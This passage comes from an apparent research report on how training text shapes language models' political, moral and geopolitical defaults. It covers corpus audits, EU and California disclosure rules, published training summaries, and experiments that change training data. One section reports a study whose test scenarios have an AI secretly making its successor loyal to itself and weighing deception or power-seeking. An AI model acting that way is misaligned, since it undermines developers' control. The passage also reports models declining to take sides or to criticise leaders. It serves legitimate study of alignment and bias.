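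The completion rate is also a poor guide to how much of the corpus comes from a given source. Waight and colleagues' models completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary web phrases, although the typical state opening was about 39 times rarer in CulturaX. An auditor who treated completion rates as shares of the corpus would probably have greatly overestimated how much state media it contained.

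Working backwards from a model's opinions doesn't reveal the mix either. In the invented example about Sunday trading, three sources together gave a 57.5% chance of a yes. A corpus with nothing at all from the third source gives the same result if the other two, which answer yes with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, have weights of 0.375 and 0.625:

0.375 × 0.7 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.2625 + 0.3125 = 0.575

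An auditor could distinguish the two mixes by asking a second question, but only if the auditor knew what answer each source would lead the model to give and post-training had not changed the answers. Neither condition holds for a commercial model.

### A public corpus in place of the secret one

Researchers often study a public web corpus instead, as Naous and Xu did with mC4. This has some basis, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both name Common Crawl as a source. But neither company says which snapshots it used, and the regional mix of Common Crawl's pages has changed a great deal between years. The companies' filters and how many times they repeat each source are also unknown.

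Both companies also train on material that a public web corpus lacks, including private datasets, some users' conversations and text generated by their own models. Anthropic also uses "acquired physical texts". A public corpus is therefore a reasonable guide to features that large web corpora share, such as American spelling, but a poor guide to features that vary between them.

### What European law requires

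The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content of any general-purpose model they offer in the EU. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and they include the language models behind the main chatbots. The duty covers open-source models and every stage of training. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text, they must give:

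- the total amount, as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- a description of the languages, and of regional or demographic characteristics if that information is relevant and readily available
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that holds more than 3% of the text from all the public datasets used
- for pages they crawled themselves, the crawlers' names, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer)
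- whether they used licensed, private, user or AI-generated data, with some description of each
- how they respected publishers' opt-outs and removed illegal content

Developers do not have to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". Suppose a developer names five large public datasets. Each must hold more than 3% of the public text, so any one of them could hold between just over 3% and just under 88%. The section on removing illegal content also excludes "data selection practices", so a developer can keep its quality classifier secret. These gaps fit poorly with the European Commission's stated aim of helping companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data.

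The list of domain names would be the most useful item for an auditor, who could compare it with lists of state media or ratings of news outlets. But it would not show how much text came from each site, and it would leave out pages that came from Common Crawl.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

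The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 53, which contains this duty, unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the duties for general-purpose models still apply and that the AI Office gained the power to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU. Such codes can cover how detailed the summaries should be, so the change removes one possible way to set a stricter standard.

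### California's AB 2013

California's law also applies to older systems but leaves more to the developer. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers to post documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026. According to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the law covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. It also requires developers to post again before each substantial modification.

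ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency* lists the main contents of the required disclosure: a high-level summary of the datasets, how the developer collected them, their size, the period they cover, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Nothing on this list concerns language, region or viewpoint. The lawyer Warrington Parker adds in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

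### Reading the published summaries

The table compares the European template with the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

| Item | Template | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | A description | "Strong English coverage", "substantial" EU and other languages | Seven languages as examples |
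| Regions | If relevant and readily available | Aims for "broad" geographic coverage | Sites from "a range of different countries" |
| Large public datasets | Names | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed specialised datasets |
| Crawled sites | Top 10% of domain names | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com |
| Share of each source | Not required | None | None |

A reader could not measure a skew in language from either summary. "Strong English coverage" could describe a corpus that is 45% English or one that is 93% English, like GPT-3's. Anthropic gives Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with "comparably lower volumes", but Korean has roughly 80 million speakers and Breton well under a million. If a corpus held similar amounts of both, Korean would be severely under-represented for its number of speakers, and a reader could not tell this from the summary.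 Neither summary has enough information about regions to detect a skew, or any information about viewpoint.

According to OpenAI's summary, the company applies publishers' blocks on its crawler to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling, where it has the information to do so. A newspaper that blocks the crawler today may therefore also disappear from OpenAI's copies of older Common Crawl snapshots. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so the policy probably reduces their share of the training text, although OpenAI's partnerships with publishers may restore some of it. OpenAI also reports using AI models to generate text in languages where training data is scarce, so some of what GPT-6 Astra learned in those languages may reflect the defaults of other models more than the views of native speakers.

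The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed 39 public summaries of training data in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version. By early December, the group's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that appeared to need one. On the tracker, GPT-6 Astra's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's has a C and a D+.

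*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method behind the grades. An evaluator rates a summary as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient on each of up to 242 points, and gives the important points more weight. A high grade means that the developer filled in the form well, but a reader may still be unable to detect a skew in the training data. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model scored 94.74% for usefulness, partly because the company trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

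### Arguments about fuller disclosure

One argument for disclosing more is accountability, since people who rely on a model for advice on law or politics have an interest in knowing whose text it learned from. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the two-year grace period for older models and warns that developers might extend it by presenting new models as mere updates.

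Disclosure would also help researchers identify the cause of a model's behaviour. The Oversight Board could not tell whether chatbots refused to criticise certain leaders because of their training data, their post-training or company rules. When the corpus is secret, critics may accuse a company of deliberate bias when the bias was unintended, and a company can blame "the internet" for its own choices. A breakdown of the corpus would rule out some explanations, though it would not settle such disputes.

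Developers object that the mix is a trade secret. Finding a good one takes many expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy it for free if it were published. This is a serious objection to publishing the exact mix, but a much weaker one to publishing rounded shares by language and region. OpenAI published language shares for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023.

Another objection is that disclosure invites lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that publishing the categories and sources of training data may create legal exposure for developers. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, so a developer has an obvious reason not to list the sites it scraped. But the AI Act's drafters wanted the summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so some of this exposure is intended.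 Disclosing what share of the text is in each language would add little legal risk.

Fuller disclosure could also make models easier to manipulate. A propagandist could use a list of the sites a developer crawls most to decide where to publish, and a description of the quality filter to decide how to write. Writing to suit the filter can work, since rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because anyone can already publish text for Common Crawl to collect.

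All three objections apply more to site lists and filter details than to broad totals. The best compromise is probably to publish rounded shares by language, region and type of source, and to let regulators or independent auditors check them in confidence against the full data. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep trade secrets they obtain under Article 53 confidential.

### Models with open corpora

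A complete audit requires a model whose developers publish the training text. AI2's OLMo 3 is the best-documented example, since its text is public for every stage, and the older Pythia can be studied alongside The Pile. Apertus is more useful for languages other than English. *Apertus* describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for version 1.5. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes that the summary for that version lacks details of the crawlers, but this matters less when researchers can examine the data directly.

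Apertus's developers applied publishers' current crawler blocks to text collected earlier, much as OpenAI appears to do. Apertus may also resemble some closed models in this way, unlike older open models. Comparing its corpus before and after the blocks were applied would show how they change the mix of news.

Findings about the direction of a default seem to carry over fairly well from open models to closed ones. GPT-4o's answers on Supreme Court cases resembled web text much as OLMo's did, and its English, like the open models', was mostly American. OLMo 3's political lean, which matches that of its corpus, is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a closed model trained largely on similar web pages.

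The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. The leading closed models are probably far larger than OLMo 3 7B, and scale can change a default in either direction. In Nayeem and Rafiei's test, the three smallest models hardly changed when asked for British English, while larger ones did, so a small open model may make a default look harder to change than it is in a larger closed one. But Waight and colleagues found that the more capable model in each commercial family was more often favourable to China in Chinese than in English, so a small model could also understate a problem. Closed models also have different post-training, which can change a default whatever the corpus contains.

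Researchers can partly overcome these limits by making a prediction with an open model and testing it on closed ones. Waight and colleagues trained an open model on scripted news, then checked whether commercial chatbots showed the expected difference between languages. If a prediction holds across several companies' models, and competing explanations predict something else, the result is good evidence of a shared cause in the training text. It can't show how much of that text any one company used.

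## Training the same model on different text

The high correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between corpora and models doesn't show that the text caused the models' political lean. To test for cause, a researcher has to change the text and keep everything else the same, including the model's design, the amount of training, any post-training and the questions. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

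It is hard to change only one thing about the training text. Removing documents shrinks the corpus, so the researcher has to replace them with other text. Adding documents that argue for a policy also increases the amount of text about that policy, so the researcher needs a second version of the corpus with equally many documents against it. Two models trained on identical text will also differ a little, because training starts from random numbers and presents documents in a random order. The researcher has to repeat the training to measure how large this difference is.

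### Adding text last or starting from scratch

In continued pretraining, researchers train a finished model further on chosen documents, as in the Llama 2 experiment with scripted Chinese news. This takes little compute, so they can compare many sets of documents. But the new text comes last in training, whereas in a real corpus it would be mixed in with other text, and this can exaggerate its effect. Continued pretraining can also hide an effect, because a small addition may hardly change a model already trained on a huge corpus.

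Training each version from scratch avoids both problems but takes far more computing. In the alignment experiment described below, training a single model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Researchers therefore usually train each version only once, so they can't measure how much the result varies by chance.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

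In an early test, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful. After training, they gave every version the Political Compass Test, whose social and economic scales run from −10 to 10.

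RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" after each proposition and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each proposition, and another program classified the reply by whether it agreed.

Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64, while news had more effect on the economic score (0.90 against 0.61). Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out in these averages, because otherwise the six-point shift from one of the three Reddit corpora would make Reddit's average social shift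 at least 2.

A shift from the starting point may also reflect the style of the training text. Reddit users might write "disagree" more often than other authors do, whatever their politics. Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning Reddit text avoids this problem. The two shifted the model in opposite directions, which suggests that the politics of the text mattered.

The researchers also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The later text usually moved the models further from the political centre than the earlier text from the same kind of source, but there were exceptions. For example, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after the inauguration than on those from before it. Training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes of either scale.

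Feng and colleagues then tested whether these leanings affected practical work. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples of hate speech, and did the same for misinformation. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly differed between versions, but the results varied with the target of the abuse:

| Added text | Hate against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against white people | Against men |
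|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against minorities, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at detecting hate against white people. Men were an exception, as the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text did worst at detecting hate against them. In misinformation detection, each side's models more readily flagged the other side's media. Overall accuracy on this task fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. All versions were later trained on the same labelled examples, so the earlier partisan text must account for most of that drop, and the task-specific training did not erase its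 influence.

### Text about AI systems

The most thorough experiment changed the text from the beginning of training, though the text was about AI rather than politics or morals. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much science fiction and AI risk research about AI behaving badly. "Alignment" here means acting as developers and users intend.

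Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline was trained on 500 billion tokens from the web corpus DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, including some multiple-choice questions. For a filtered version of this data, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI and negative text about other intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the documents in the first stage and 7.88% in the second. The researchers replaced these with repeats of unflagged documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

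The other two versions were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% generated documents, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. For one version, the added documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations. For the other, they described AI systems behaving well and explained why the systems had rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad action. For instance, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of bad actions chosen before post-training.

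| Version | Questions covered by the documents (%) | Held-back questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would choose the bad action half the time, so the baseline's 45% shows only a slight preference for good behaviour, and 51% is close to guessing. The margins of error include variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not variation between training runs, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be chance.

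The drop to 9% is far too large for that, and it carried over to the held-back questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so the held-back ones were not wholly new, but the model had not read documents tailored to them. The filter removed neutral as well as alarming text about AI, so its effect doesn't establish which kind had made the baseline worse.

All four models then received the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the bad action 34% of the time and the version with good behaviour added did so 9% of the time. Roughly two thirds of the gap between them remained, 25 points compared with 36 before post-training. It might have shrunk further if more of the safety examples had concerned deception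 or seeking power, since they were mostly about dangerous requests and abusive content.

After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining unexpectedly chose bad actions less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, but this remains a guess because they trained each version only once. The added documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, from 0.49 for the baseline to 0.45 for the version trained on text about good behaviour throughout.

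### Would moral and political text work the same way?

The added documents matched the test unusually closely, because the prompt described the model as an AI assistant and the documents described what AI assistants do. A newspaper column about rent control doesn't describe an AI, so it doesn't directly indicate which side a model's assistant character should take.

The amount of competing text also matters. Few ordinary web pages describe an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers, so the generated documents probably made up much of the models' training text on the subject. Political text is far more common. In Dolma3, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Adding right-leaning documents equal to 1% of the corpus would reduce the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to about 1.21 (3.84 / 3.17), a large change that would still leave more documents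 on the left. If the same number of added documents all discussed a single policy, they could easily outnumber the rest of the corpus's documents about it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used training text closer to ordinary moral text. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents, such as policy reports, that associated concern for animals with good results. This model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example questions and compassionate answers. The advantage disappeared after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

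The comparison favours the documents because they supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the example answers supplied only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers that discussed animals the way it does. The documents were partly about AI, since their template included the claim that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can change a model's moral attitude, but it doesn't separate the effect of moral argument from the effect of describing how an AI ought to feel.

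These experiments make it very likely that political text affects a model's political defaults, but they don't establish how much a realistic change in the mix of text would shift those defaults. A more direct test, which none of them included, would be to train models from scratch on one corpus with different shares of left- and right-leaning documents, then ask them all about the same policies.

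### Models that have read only old text

A more extreme way to change a corpus is to exclude all recent text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computation.

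The two corpora differ in more than date, so comparing the twin models would show the combined effect of all the differences. The old corpus has no forum posts or shopping sites, and it is full of errors from scanning printed pages. In the developers' tests, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

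Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, allows a finer comparison. According to daily.dev, its models have 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens of training text, with separate versions for text up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Asking all five about democracy or empire could show how default views change as the training text extends to later years.

Most evidence about such models' attitudes is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Ranke-4B's developers, quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*, say the 1913 version lists Balkan tensions among the gravest dangers to peace. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model trained on classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces offensive views on gender,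 ethnicity and social hierarchy.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives samples from models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When a prompt began with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", both models tested continued with antisemitic text. The smaller one, with 107 million parameters, described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The larger one, with 349 million, imitated a demographic analysis with invented statistics. The larger model wrote a birth notice when given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw. The samples show that the models can produce antisemitic text when a prompt raises the topic, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

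One small study has measured talkie's moral views. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. It sampled verdicts on each sentence from talkie and GPT-5.5, 25 times per model. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. Talkie's sample answers included a defence of the death penalty and a claim that differences of race harm a marriage.

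This is good evidence that the two models differ, but little evidence of how much they differ on ordinary moral questions. The researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, some of them because public opinion had changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 at first declined to take a side in 94 of 300 samples, so they made it choose. GPT-5.5 and talkie also differ in size and post-training, not just in training text. Yakura and colleagues recommend testing the web-trained twin instead, but did not do so.

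Talkie also did not clearly match the opinions of its time. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some disagreement may reflect changes in opinion after talkie's text ends. The written record is also a poor sample of the people alive in 1930, because it overrepresents those who could write, publish and have their work preserved.

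Most of a model's training text can also be much older than its cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, most of them between 1800 and 1900. About 98% came from books in Harvard's library collections. Such a model is closer to an average of nineteenth-century books than to a newspaper reader in 1913. Talkie's corpus probably leans towards its later decades, when publishers produced more. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a specified decade.

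### Leaks from later text

Old corpora often contain some newer writing. A library may date every volume of a journal by the first one, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old novel. Talkie's developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the model still learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking several models about 1,744 historical events. Under the looser of two standards, talkie's chat version showed real knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The base version scored 8.8% and 0.3%. The base version's lower figure for later events doesn't prove that its training text contained less about them, because it also failed to answer most questions about events before the cutoff.

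When later text leaks into a corpus of old writing, its values are harder to detect than its facts. A question about the 1964 Civil Rights Act exposed a leak in TypewriterLM, but a preface from the 1960s could reflect that decade's attitudes to race or marriage without mentioning any event. Such text would usually make a model's views more modern, so researchers would underestimate the effect of the old corpus.

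Chat training can also introduce modern attitudes. Talkie's developers first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this changed its behaviour in anachronistic ways. An earlier, smaller talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles after its chat training. The etiquette manuals could also push the model towards older attitudes, by giving rules of polite conduct more weight than they had in the original corpus.

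It is unclear how much of this applies to the survey answers, because one appendix of *Time Machine Experiments* describes the deployed talkie as instruction-tuned, while another describes the historical model as not instruction-tuned. Testing the base versions of talkie and its twin would avoid the problem.

TypewriterLM's developers tried to limit modern influence by accepting only answers whose words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and selected the examples. The version trained on about 1,000 examples followed instructions less well than talkie, but one trained on 287,860 examples did about as well. Researchers can therefore make a model trained on old text usable without having a modern model write the training answers, although the choice of questions may still bring in modern concerns.

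### Dose, timing and size

Very different amounts of text have changed models' answers. The animal-welfare documents came to about 5 million tokens and the scripted Chinese news to at most 3.3 million, while the documents about well-behaved AI came to 5.5 billion when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining. The smaller amounts were enough to change a finished model's answers. The effect of the animal-welfare documents soon faded, but much of the effect of the AI documents remained after further training on 4 billion tokens of conversations. Using more text may make the effect last longer, though these two experiments also differed in subject and training method.

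A small amount of text added at the end of pretraining can have about as much effect as a much larger amount spread throughout. Tice and colleagues made another version of their model by adding only 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI, mixed with as many ordinary ones, at the end of pretraining. After post-training, it chose bad actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on 11 times as many such tokens throughout. Before post-training, the late additions had the larger effect, and late documents about bad behaviour made the model worse. A researcher who adds text last will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of scattering the same number of tokens through a corpus. An auditor should also count the text in the final stage of pretraining separately.

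Far less is known about how model size changes these effects. The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and none of the studies changed the balance of moral or political text at several model sizes while keeping everything else the same. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretraining has a more lasting influence in larger models with more training data. If that holds for values, the largest commercial models may keep the defaults they learned in pretraining more firmly than these experiments suggest, but those models also receive much more post-training.

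## What later training keeps, strengthens or overturns

Auditing a training corpus helps predict a chatbot's defaults only if the defaults learned from it survive post-training, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Some argue that the corpus sets a model's values and post-training only refines them. Others argue that the defaults users see come mainly from the example answers, judges and rules that the developer chooses later. Experiments support both positions, and the math of reward training shows how each could be right in some cases.

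### The reward formula

After training on example answers, developers often use people's judgements between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the assistant to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result of this trade-off, which Dierking and colleagues use as their starting point, is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

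The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger β weakens the penalty, so the reward has more influence relative to the starting model.

When there are two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first by exp(β × the difference in reward). Suppose the base model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher, and β is 20. The odds of the first answer rise from 60/40 = 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(2) = 11.1, so its share rises to 91.7%. If it had started at 20%, its odds would have risen from 0.25 to 1.85, and its share to 64.9%.

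The starting mix still matters, since the same reward produces 91.7% from one mix and 64.9% from the other. But a reward gap of only 0.1 was enough to overturn a four-to-one majority. Under the usual method of training a reward model, a gap that small corresponds to judges preferring one answer 52.5% of the time.

If two answers earn the same reward, their proportions stay as they were after pretraining, whatever the value of β. But if β is 100 and the reward gap is still 0.1, the answer that started at 20% ends at 99.98%, and the corpus hardly matters. Training the model to imitate example answers can override the corpus even more completely, because that method has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

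### Models and their makers

The best-known evidence for the developer's influence is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person. This method avoids the artificial survey questions that make many models refuse or contradict themselves.

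Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, and rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians less favourably. That comparison mixes the effect of the maker with the effect of the language, so comparisons within one language are more useful. In English, Google's Gemini gave higher ratings to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok gave relatively higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's and Baidu's models also differed from each other.

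Two American companies probably train on much of the same English web, so a gap between their models suggests that company decisions matter. But Buyl and colleagues count the selection of training text among those decisions, and they did not try to identify causes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how generously each model rates text. The thesis fits some subjects better than others. On the moral questionnaires that Haslett and colleagues used, both Chinese and American models were closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones.

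Bladon and Bent make the stronger claim that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than pretraining. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles, and scored each model by its log odds of siding with a given country, where 0 is neutral.

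Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China before post-training and +2.91 after it, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It was the only one of the seven models to end up clearly favouring China. All three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction their maker's location would suggest. With only seven models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

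Even Qwen's result depends on the format. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Qwen chose China only about half the time, although the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. The base models were not perfectly neutral either. All seven scored below zero on China, which would fit a slight lean shared by their corpora, though Mistral's score is unreliable because its base model gave the two answer letters almost no probability. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may hold biases that multiple-choice questions fail to reveal.

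In a further test with invented countries, the post-trained Qwen was most favourable to "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favourable to "Bretherland", which sounds English. Alibaba's post-training examples are very unlikely to have mentioned either. The model presumably learned from its corpus which names sound Chinese, and post-training may then have taught it to favour countries with such names.

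### Swapping the example answers

A base model can look neutral and still determine what post-training does to it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". One test measured whether prior beliefs distort logical judgement, on a scale from −1 to 1. The base versions of OLMo and Google's T5 both scored close to zero, but after each model's own instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

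The researchers then trained each base model on the other's instruction data, repeated the training with three random starts, and compared the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. A check with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported this.

This makes a neutral base model weaker evidence that its corpus is not a source of bias. It is less clear that the corpus caused the difference, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Cognitive biases may also behave differently from values. A company can easily write examples that praise a country, but few would deliberately train a model to be swayed by how a survival rate is worded.

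### Reward models with inherited values

The reward in the formula comes from a reward model, which is itself a language model pretrained on a corpus of text, so the reward is not an independent human judgement. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "family".

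The researchers used 54 versions of the question. Half asked for something positive and half for something negative, such as the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, as one would expect if the two groups had different values. The difference was of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It was a difference of emphasis, since the Llama-based models also ranked communion words highly. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

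The researchers found the same contrast in the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any post-training. They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-trained versions of both, using identical judgements and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. A similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve part of the original model.

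Pretraining can therefore enter the formula twice, once through the base probabilities and again through the reward. A developer who collects judgements from a balanced panel may still get rewards that favour the outlook of whichever model the developer started from. The experiment can't show which text produced the contrast, because Meta and Google have not published the corpora. Its one-word answers are also very different from ordinary advice. The experiment is strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences from the models they are built from, but it doesn't show how much those preferences change a finished assistant.

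### Moral distinctions in base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they recorded a model's internal state as it read scenarios about that concern, and subtracted the average state for other scenarios to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern lay further along that direction than comparison posts.

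All seven base models had directions that separated posts on all five concerns before any developer had trained the models to give moral advice, though some of the separations were weak. In their summary, the researchers report only that a direction would rank a random pair of posts correctly more than 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

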